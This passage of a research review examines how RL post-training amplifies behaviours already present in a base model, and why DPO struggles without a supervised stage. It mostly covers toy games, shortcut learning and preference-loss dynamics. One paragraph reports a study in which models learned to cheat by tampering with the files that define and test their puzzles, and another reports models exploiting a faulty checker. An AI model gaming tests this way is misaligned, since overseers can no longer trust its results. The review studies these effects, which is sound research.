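Rarity alone cannot explain why the sparse mathematics run stalled. At a success rate of 3.92%, a group of eight responses contains at least one correct answer about 27% of the time, so the policy should have had plenty to learn from. Qwen2-7B started from a slightly lower rate on the film quotation and reached 99.9%.

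These results support a narrower claim about dense rewards than the one Clay and colleagues make. Dense rewards succeeded only in models that already showed the behaviour at a measurable rate, the lowest being 0.31%, and every model that started at zero stayed there. This is consistent with the theorem that step-by-step rewards remove the base model barrier. The theorem assumes the model has a reasonable chance of continuing a correct beginning, and suppression may have removed that chance as well.

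### Counting successful groups

With four models, the starting rates are far apart. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) covered starting rates across three orders of magnitude by training small models from scratch on a text game.

In the game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and two tools lie beside it, say a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of cases the rule has secretly changed, so that the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key looks the same either way. After $k$ failures, the probability that the rule has changed is

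$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^{k}}$$

This is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. When only one try remains, the hammer is the better choice if the figure is above 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers used two scripted players to generate nine million training games for each set. One player switched at sensible moments, and the other kept using the key until it had failed four times. The researchers changed the mix of players to set how often the games showed a switch after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions down to 1 in 23,000. The models, most with 10.7 million parameters, learned to switch about as often as the players in their training games. The researchers then trained each model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The standard run had 102,400 attempts.

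Learning was nearly all or nothing. The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch on all nine rules, 138 on none and 19 on some. When the switch was most common in the games, 21 of 30 runs learned more than half of the rules. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training made the switch even rarer in those 90 runs, cutting its small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning reward.

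One number, calculated before training, predicts which runs take off. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

$$D=\sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^{G}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that the base model switches at the right time and wins in a single attempt at problem $i$, $G$ is the group size, and $r$ is the number of times the run presents each problem. Across 400 runs, those with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of taking off. The chance was one in ten with about 10 expected successful groups and nine in ten with about 80.

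The number of groups predicts the outcome better than the number of attempts. With the most common switch and the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when they had 256. Runs with groups of 256 covered only 400 problems. About 5% of those, or 20, would have had a changed rule, so at most about 20 groups could succeed. A second successful attempt in a group adds little to the first. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of runs that took off from 1 in 10 to all 10.

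The count also shows that a behaviour no run has learned may only need more training. No run had learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave 20 new runs four or eight times as much training, and 15 learned it, against a prediction of 15.1. They estimate that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original training budget for an even chance of being learned. When they divided one budget into eight fresh starts from the base model, 3 of 10 seeds learned the switch at least once, compared with 9 of 10 for a single continuous run.

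They then changed the training recipe in twelve ways, including the learning rate, optimiser and model size. The number of successful groups remained the best predictor in every case, but the threshold changed. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong KL penalty required about one and a half times as many. The threshold of 35 is therefore specific to this game and recipe.

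### How a rule spread to untried cases

In one run of the puzzle game, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules. Its probability of switching tools on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain this by the structure that the rules share. Each rule has an obstacle, a usual tool, and an alternative that is the usual tool for some other obstacle. The base model learned switching from all the rules together, so a win on any one of them probably strengthens the same internal mechanism. Once that mechanism is strong enough, switching increases on every rule. Shared features have the same effect in linear softmax policies. The explanation remains a hypothesis for the networks in this study, because the researchers did not examine their internals.

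The result complicates the claim that training only amplifies existing behaviour, because whether a behaviour already existed depends on how one describes it. During training, the model had never used the hammer on this chest, but it had changed tools after repeated failure on other obstacles and won.

Training on some prompts does not always help much on similar ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled test in which some problems came in a context that was rare in earlier training. Reward barely improved when 0–1% of the reinforcement learning data used that context, and improved substantially at 10% or more.

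### Building procedures from familiar steps

Reasoning often requires a chain of steps, unlike switching tools, which is a single decision. A model may be able to perform each step without ever completing the chain. To study this, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language in which they could check every step a model wrote (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*).

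The language has 20 letters and a set of rules for replacing a letter with a longer string, or the string with the letter. A small transformer was pre-trained on random chains of these replacements, made one at a time. In the test, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the ordinary step-by-step solution just fits. Each further level adds a step, so the model has to use the rules more efficiently or find a shortcut to stay within the limit. For example, if *ae* reduces to *c* and *bc* reduces to *a*, a valid shortcut goes from *bae* straight to *a*. The pre-training data contained no such shortcuts.

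Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pre-trained model solved only 62.5% of the problems at difficulty 1, 18.75% at difficulty 2, 6.25% at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After GRPO on difficulties 1 to 3, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The reward checked only the format and the final letter. At first, successful solutions mostly used single steps. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps at around 12,500.

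The tests at difficulties 4 and 5 had only 16 problems each. Zero successes in about 16,000 samples puts the average success rate somewhere below 0.02%, so success may have been very rare rather than impossible. The more useful finding is that the shortcuts the model learned on easier problems, which earned reward from the start, carried over to problems it had almost no chance of solving before.

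Learning from failures also mattered. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, samples responses and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. It improved faster at first, then levelled off, and produced many more invalid shortcuts. Suppose two of eight responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the shortcut along with the rest of that successful response. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common in the failures (5/6) than in the successes (1/2).

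Abdulsalam and colleagues also changed the pre-training data, producing two sets with about the same proportion of reducing steps. In one set the steps tended to follow each other in chains, while in the other they were more scattered. The shortcuts emerged much more strongly from the chained data. The model needed to know the steps and to have practised putting one after another.

They found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, a much larger pre-trained model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Supervised examples first taught it to remove one logic gate at a time. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four levels that required shortcuts, with 16 attempts per circuit. The starting policy rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per circuit. Training had never required one shortcut that closely resembled the learned ones, but the model applied it on 7 of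 the 9 circuits where it was relevant. It never used a structurally different shortcut, despite 11 opportunities.

A less favourable starting point gave a less favourable result in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026). The models applied two operations to five-digit strings. One operation moved the digits round by one place, and the other added three to the first digit. Supervised training brought three small models to near-perfect accuracy on each operation alone. Some versions were then trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. All versions went through the same GRPO training, which rewarded only completely correct sequences of two to four operations. The table gives the success rate of a single attempt before and after GRPO.

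| Combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without combined examples, two of the three models learned nothing, although they could carry out both operations. Gemma, the third, had done no better on the test problems before reinforcement learning began. But Qu found in the training logs that it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes are probably why it could start learning. They also show why test results can mislead researchers about what a training run will find.

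Some models were trained on the first operation by itself, but the second appeared only in 300 examples that combined the two. These models ended with success rates of 17–40% on combined problems, yet still scored close to zero on the second operation by itself. Failing a test of one component is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use that component as part of a solution.

### Competition between behaviours

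A starting model usually has several ways of answering, and training can favour one at the expense of the rest. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models on known mixtures of mathematics data with solutions in three recognisable formats, two using program code and one using ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The model usually converged on one format within the first pass through the data.

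The most common format at the start did not always come to dominate during training. In one model with 150 million parameters, 62% of the initial answers followed one code format and 28% followed another, but the second format, which was more accurate, became dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of data in the first format, the initial shares stayed similar and the second format was still more accurate, but the first became dominant and accuracy fell. Models with a billion parameters tended to converge on ordinary language, in one case even though it was the rarest format at the start and a code format was more accurate. Neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy was enough to predict which format would dominate, perhaps because some formats improve faster than others once training begins.

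Training on GSM8K also helped with harder problems. The billion-parameter model pre-trained on all three formats went from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and a model pre-trained on only the simplest code format went from 4.8% to 9.6%. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to a one-billion-parameter model's pre-training increased the later gain from reinforcement learning by more than making the model four times larger did.

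Frequency also matters for unwanted behaviour. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in a programming environment where they could either solve the puzzle or cheat by tampering with the files that define and test it. When eight models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in over 96% of its answers, while Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, raising the share that involved cheating from 5% to 10% or 20% made cheating emerge sooner in all three small models tested.

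The gradient of a softmax policy would suggest this result, since the push on a response is its probability multiplied by its advantage in reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment that tested this relationship more directly by making a checker accept wrong answers that contained a certain feature. Accuracy fell more when the feature's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave was larger. When the word "python" was enough to earn reward, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A feature that earned the undeserved reward only half the time did not spread.

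### Random rewards

If training can amplify behaviours that are already common in a model, a reward that carries no information might still improve some models. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

Clay and colleagues tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. With 100 mathematics prompts, random rewards again improved the Qwen model. With 10,000 varied conversation prompts, its score on the MATH benchmark hardly changed and its score on another set of competition problems fell. OLMo 3 got worse even when trained on a narrow set of mathematics prompts, and its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%.

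Their explanation is that the policy samples its common responses most often, so chance rewards reinforce those most. This would help a model whose common answers are right. But OLMo 3 was right 86% of the time on GSM8K before training, so the explanation seems incomplete.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to test problems that had leaked into its pre-training data. Random rewards would then help Qwen retrieve memorised answers, and it made no meaningful gain on newly generated ten-step calculations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses another proposal, that the cap on update size favours tokens that are already probable. Researchers haven't settled on an explanation, but all of these place the source of the improvement in the starting model, since random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

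### What small models and toy tasks cannot show

None of these experiments used human preferences. The closest substitute was the judge in the AIME experiment, which had access to the solution. A count of successful groups has no obvious meaning when a reward model gives every response a graded score, so the threshold of 35 is little help in estimating how much preference learning a rare behaviour would need.

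The toy tasks also make behaviour unusually easy to define, because it is clear whether a policy uses the hammer or whether a replacement is valid. "Being tactful" and "admitting uncertainty" have no such clear boundary, and a large pre-trained model has probably been trained on many partial examples of both. Those examples could make a desired behaviour easier to reach than in a small model trained on one kind of game, but they could also introduce competing habits that the game leaves out.

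Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to repeat their test on OLMo-3-7B but could not run reinforcement learning on it. The model's final version won only 60% of the ordinary games, mostly because it wrote invalid actions. Their fitted curve also failed to predict results for learning rates and model sizes outside the range used to fit it.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence from a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters. It reports that a behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning, combined with its advantage in reward, predicted how reinforcement learning would change that behaviour. This is consistent with the small experiments, but a prediction is weaker evidence of cause than setting the frequency directly.

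## Preference training on fixed data without a supervised stage

Standard DPO doesn't have to search for rare responses, because the preferred response is already in the dataset. Training can raise its probability however rarely the starting policy would have written it. Several groups have used DPO to train base models directly on stored pairs, without supervised fine-tuning, and it usually does badly, which suggests that search isn't the only difficulty. Most of these experiments used human or AI judgements of open-ended answers.

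### The Zephyr comparison

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Hugging Face ran an early and influential test. In *ZEPHYR*, they turned the base model Mistral 7B into a chat model in two stages. For the supervised stage, they used UltraChat, which has about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by various models and scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

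They also trained Mistral with some of the stages missing to find out what each stage contributed. The table gives results on two tests. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
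| SFT on UltraChat, then on the preferred UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without the supervised stage, models are "not able to learn at all from feedback". The table can't show this, because it has no score for the base Mistral model. If that model would have scored 3 on MT-Bench, DPO alone improved it considerably. The DPO run also made only one pass through the pairs, at a peak learning rate forty times lower than that used for SFT. A rate that suits refining a finished chat model may be too low to turn a base model into one.

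The sample answers are more informative than the scores. One question was what position you are in after overtaking the second person in a race. The model trained with DPO alone answered correctly, in the same words as the model that had gone through both stages, but then repeatedly printed the markers that separate speakers' turns instead of stopping.

### What the DPO loss leaves out

The DPO loss suggests why stopping might be hard to learn. Split a response $y$ into its content $c$ and the marker $e$ that ends it. The log-ratio $h_\theta$ then has two parts:

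$$h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e\mid x,c)}$$

Suppose a base model ends its turn after a complete answer 1% of the time, and training raises this to 90% after preferred and rejected answers alike. Both log-ratios rise by $\log 90$, or about 4.5. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between them, so it does not change. The supervised fine-tuning loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, falls by 4.5.

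The same holds for anything else the two responses have in common, such as a layout in numbered steps or the habit of answering a question instead of continuing it. The model may still learn some of these shared features by accident during DPO, since changes to one response rarely carry over perfectly to the other, but the loss does not directly reward them. This argument is based on the formula, and Tunstall and colleagues did not test it.

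### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) is the most thorough study of the question. It examines how a developer with a fixed number of training examples should divide them between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs. The study made more than 1,000 training runs on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and GSM8K mathematics. Budgets went up to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none were demonstrations.

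With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, comparisons became the better choice. In every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. Demonstrations may cost more than comparisons, so the researchers repeated the analysis at several relative prices. At most of these prices, it was still worth buying some demonstrations first and then mainly comparisons.

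Cutting the share of demonstrations from a quarter to zero, however, made the results worse. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. When they applied DPO directly to the smaller base models, it brought little or no improvement on any task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following as the number of preference pairs grew, but it improved only modestly at mathematics.

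A few demonstrations fixed this. The researchers trained the larger Llama model on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. Using less than 10% of the data budget for SFT improved results on tasks such as GSM8K by 15–20%. The same pattern appeared with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The benefit was more gradual in instruction following.

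To see what had changed, they read 50 of the model's GSM8K answers by hand, checking whether each was correct, showed any reasoning in steps, and followed the exact format specified in the prompt. The base model often replied with a bare number or phrase, although its instructions specified numbered steps. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, it attempted steps more often, but it didn't reliably follow the format and was hardly more accurate. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs instead, it was much better at following the format and much more accurate.

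In one example, the models were asked for the price of a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels, one costing $33 and the other twice as much, together cost five dollars less than the boots, so the correct answer is $104. The base model answered $200. The model trained only on preference pairs began a numbered list, went wrong, and kept repeating the same meaningless sum. The model trained only on 1,000 demonstrations set out the steps clearly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them. The model trained on both demonstrations and preference pairs answered $104.

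Response lengths support the same conclusion. The 50 answers averaged 289 characters for the base model, 568 after training on pairs alone, and 446 after training on demonstrations and then pairs. The average in the training data was 457.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the gap between mathematics and the more stylistic tasks to how far the desired answers are from what the base model usually writes. A base model tends to answer a word problem in a phrase, so a worked solution is a large departure, which DPO penalises. Summaries and replies to instructions are probably closer to what the model already writes, so comparisons can adjust them.

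Their mathematics data complicate this explanation. The responses in the preference pairs came from a Llama model trained on 1,000 demonstrations. Many pairs therefore probably contained two answers in the right format, and DPO training on these would teach a model little about the format. GPT-4o considered format when scoring the responses, but a wrong solution in perfect format got 3 out of 5, while a correct one with a formatting slip got 4.

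The same choice of data also favoured the runs with demonstrations because, after 1,000 demonstrations, the Llama model closely resembled the model that had written the pairs, and DPO tends to work better on responses like the policy's own. The demonstrations came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers, so the demonstrations may have taught some mathematics too. The supervised stage therefore changed the model's output format, its suitability as a reference policy and possibly its mathematical ability together.

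### A small model that did without

One recent result seems to contradict all this. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026), DPO alone nearly matched supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters. The task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. DPO alone reached 89.46% accuracy, SFT alone reached 89.87%, and nine passes of SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05%. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small may be noise.

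The task explains why DPO did so well. The model chose between two labels, and the correct label served as the preferred response and the wrong one as the rejected response. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. Its probability is then $\sigma(z)$, and the supervised loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang's version of DPO has no reference policy, so its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)]\big)=-\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

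The two losses differ only in the factor $\beta$, which was 0.2. In this experiment, "DPO alone" was in effect supervised classification, and Feng and Yang nearly say so when they attribute the result to the similarity of the two signals. With only two possible answers, the model also doesn't have to learn a format or when to stop.

Their other task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, would have been a better test, but they did not try DPO there without SFT. Adding DPO after SFT improved the overlap with Shakespeare's text by at most 0.28 points, about as much as the score varied between random seeds.

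### ORPO puts the two stages into one loss

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) is designed to start from a base model. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) first tested the effect of the supervised stage by fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on preferred responses only. The rejected responses also became more probable, roughly in step with the preferred ones. Supervised training was teaching the model what the two kinds of response had in common, which the DPO loss leaves out, but not how to tell them apart.

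ORPO therefore keeps the supervised loss and adds a term that separates the two responses:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

$P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens, and $\mathrm{odds}_\theta=P_\theta/(1-P_\theta)$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference term. ORPO has no reference policy and no separate supervised stage. But the first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred response, so ORPO merges the supervised stage with preference learning instead of removing it.

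Most of the training signal also comes from the imitation term. For example, if $\lambda=0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, and $P_\theta$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, with a ratio of 1.5. The imitation term then pushes $\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ up with strength 1, and the preference term adds 0.08. The preference term also pushes the rejected response's log-probability down with a strength of about 0.07.

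On Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, ORPO won 6.35% of comparisons against GPT-4 in AlpacaEval 2, a harder version of the benchmark, while SFT followed by DPO won 0.78%. That baseline looks weak, and when the researchers applied the same two-stage recipe to Llama 2, the outputs were too poor to evaluate. On Mistral 7B, ORPO won 11.33% or 12.20%, depending on how clean the data were. This was about level with the 10.99% won by Zephyr, a published model that starts from the same base. ORPO used only UltraFeedback, whereas Zephyr also used UltraChat.

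ORPO seemed to do better against SFT followed by DPO as models got larger. Hong and colleagues compared the two methods on three small models, using a reward model as the judge. On one dataset of human preferences, ORPO won 41.7% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, it won 48.8%, 50.5% and 57.8%.

A later comparison favours separate stages. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with each recipe and tuned the settings for each. They used UltraFeedback for both stages, taking the preferred responses as demonstrations, so the two-stage models had no extra data. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length:

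| Starting point | Training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | SFT only | 6.7% |
| Base model | ORPO | 14.8% |
| After SFT | ORPO | 13.4% |
| After SFT | ORPO's preference term only | 24.1% |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4% |

ORPO from the base model more than doubled the score of SFT alone, so it clearly learned from the comparisons. But training on imitation first and comparisons afterwards worked far better than training on both together. The imitation term may be the reason. Keeping it after SFT nearly halved the score (third row), perhaps because it still pushes the policy to imitate when there is little left to gain from imitation.

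Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of data in the supervised stage, this time using UltraChat. With 5–10% of the data (roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations), the models reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) also reports that DPO on fixed data needs to start from a fine-tuned model, and finds that ORPO seems to depend less on one.

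### Methods that tolerate a base model

KTO is a better challenge to the supervised stage than ORPO, because it has no separate imitation term. In the notation used for DPO, the loss with equal weights is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y)-z_0]\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt]1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-h_\theta(x,y)]\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

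Here $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference overall. A good response has to gain more than that to count as progress.

*KTO* (2024) reports that Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. The training data were mostly human preferences, and GPT-4 judged the results. No other method in the comparison could skip SFT without doing worse. Models trained with DPO alone rambled and invented whole conversations, much as the Zephyr model had. KTO kept responses at about their original length, while DPO made them much longer. The paper suggests that this is why KTO avoided the problem, but the length difference describes how the methods' outputs differed more than it explains why.

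*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split with Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback. Without SFT, DPO and a close variant called IPO did poorly on MT-Bench, while KTO and another method, CPO, did about as well as models that had gone through SFT. CPO's success is unsurprising because its loss, like ORPO's, includes an imitation term. KTO has no such term, so its success means that the need for a supervised stage is partly a weakness of DPO.

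### Format, ability or reference

Ability is the least well supported of the three things a supervised stage might supply. Saeidi and colleagues also tested their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where scores depend little on how a model writes. Every method scored 2.6 to 3.5 points higher without SFT. DPO alone scored 63.1%, compared with 59.9% for SFT followed by DPO. The models that did so badly in conversation therefore did not lack the knowledge to do better. It also seems unlikely that 1,000 worked solutions taught an 8-billion-parameter model most of its arithmetic, although they may have helped a little.

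A suitable reference policy probably matters to DPO, but the evidence is indirect. Raghavendra and colleagues weakened the pull of the base model by lowering $\beta$ from its usual 0.1. Mathematics scores rose only slightly, less than one would expect if that pull were the main obstacle. KTO also uses the base model as its reference when it skips SFT, so a fine-tuned reference can't be a general requirement.

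The format explanation fits the most evidence. It accounts for the correct riddle answer followed by a stream of markers, the small number of demonstrations needed, and the good MMLU scores. It may also explain an apparent conflict between two results on mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues found that both DPO and KTO gained a lot on GSM8K from a short supervised stage, but in the KTO paper, skipping that stage lowered Llama 3 8B's score only from 60.2% to 57.9%. The KTO test included eight worked examples in the prompt, which showed the model how to set out an answer, while Raghavendra and colleagues included none. The two studies also used different training data and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

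A cleaner test would start DPO from the base model with the fine-tuned model as the reference, then swap the two. That would separate the value of a good reference from the value of a good starting point. Neither Tunstall and colleagues nor Raghavendra and colleagues ran this test.

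## When the preference data come from another model

Supervised fine-tuning may also help DPO by reducing the mismatch between the policy and its data. Public preference datasets mostly contain responses from other models, and training on the preferred ones first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended, brings the reference policy closer to those responses. If this is why fine-tuning helps, it should matter less when the policy generates the responses itself. The mismatch is probably greatest for a base model, which assigns very low probability to polished chat replies, whether preferred or rejected.

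### A loss that depends only on a difference

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 40. The gap between the two log-ratios is then 30, and the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[-10-(-40)]\big)=-\log\sigma(3)\approx 0.05$$

The loss on this pair started at 0.69, so little of it is left for DPO to reduce. But the preferred response is now about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less likely than before training. Raising the preferred response's log-probability by 30 and leaving the rejected one's unchanged would have produced the same loss.

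The harmful route is often easier because a single very unlikely token can make a whole response very unlikely, while raising a response's probability by a large amount requires many tokens to become more likely. When both responses become less likely, the probability they lose moves to other responses, and the loss function does not control which ones.

### The squeezing effect

Much of it can go to whatever the policy already favoured. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and trace it to the softmax function. Consider a single position in a response, where token $i$ has probability $\pi_i$. An update of size $\eta$ that pushes down a rejected token $l$ changes the scores $z$ that go into the softmax by

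$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,\pi_i\quad\text{for every other token } i$$

Every other score rises in proportion to the token's probability, so the most likely token gains most. This made-up example with four tokens and $\eta=1$ compares pushing down an unlikely token with pushing down a likely one:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
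| A | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 1%, raises A by nine percentage points and cuts the probabilities of B and C nearly in half. Pushing down A makes all the alternatives more likely. Responses sampled from the policy consist mostly of tokens like A, while another model's responses contain more tokens like D.

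DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response. In this simple model, if a preferred and a rejected token competed at the same position, the two updates would cancel for all the other tokens. But the responses in a pair soon diverge, and the updates then apply to predictions that follow different text, so they need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in whole responses, so they also looked for it in real models.

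They trained six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets, first with SFT and then with DPO. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of many responses, including the preferred one, the rejected one and rephrasings of both. All of these probabilities fell during DPO. The researchers also recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred responses had risen during SFT, from −130 to −90.

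So the policy's most likely outputs were becoming even more likely, whether or not anyone had preferred them. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why DPO can produce repetitive text, and it may also be why base models trained with DPO alone give looping answers. Here DPO amplifies existing behaviour as a side effect of the method, not because the feedback rewarded it.

The squeezing effect also complicates the case for SFT as a repair, because longer SFT before DPO made the later fall in probability worse. This fits the theory, in which the effect is stronger when the policy concentrates probability on a few tokens. Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to include the rejected responses alongside the preferred ones in SFT, so that they were less unlikely when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this policy won 47% of comparisons with one fine-tuned only on preferred responses, whether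 ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same analysis to models that process images as well as text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO reduces the weight of pairs that the policy already separates well, but often not by enough. Lowering a response's probability may not always be safe even when the response is sampled from the current policy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which samples new responses at every iteration, and still finds it useful to score tokens before an update to identify harmful ones.

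### Pairs that are too similar

Preferred responses can also lose probability for reasons other than a mismatch with the policy. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the general phenomenon likelihood displacement. They trained models on a single prompt to prefer one one-word answer to another, and averaged the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability over ten such prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

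A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model computes a vector that summarises the text so far, and scores each token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. In the simplified model, these vectors have only one dimension, which runs from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the summary in the direction of the difference between them, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. A move of one unit changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but "Yes" is the only one of the three whose score rises. The summary moves towards agreement because the subtraction cancels the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share, leaving only the fact that "No" is less negative.

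For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the summary vectors the model computes along the preferred response, $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers split public preference data by this score and trained three models on each part. The preferred responses lost more probability in parts with higher scores and gained probability in the parts with the lowest scores. The number of edits between the two texts did not predict these changes.

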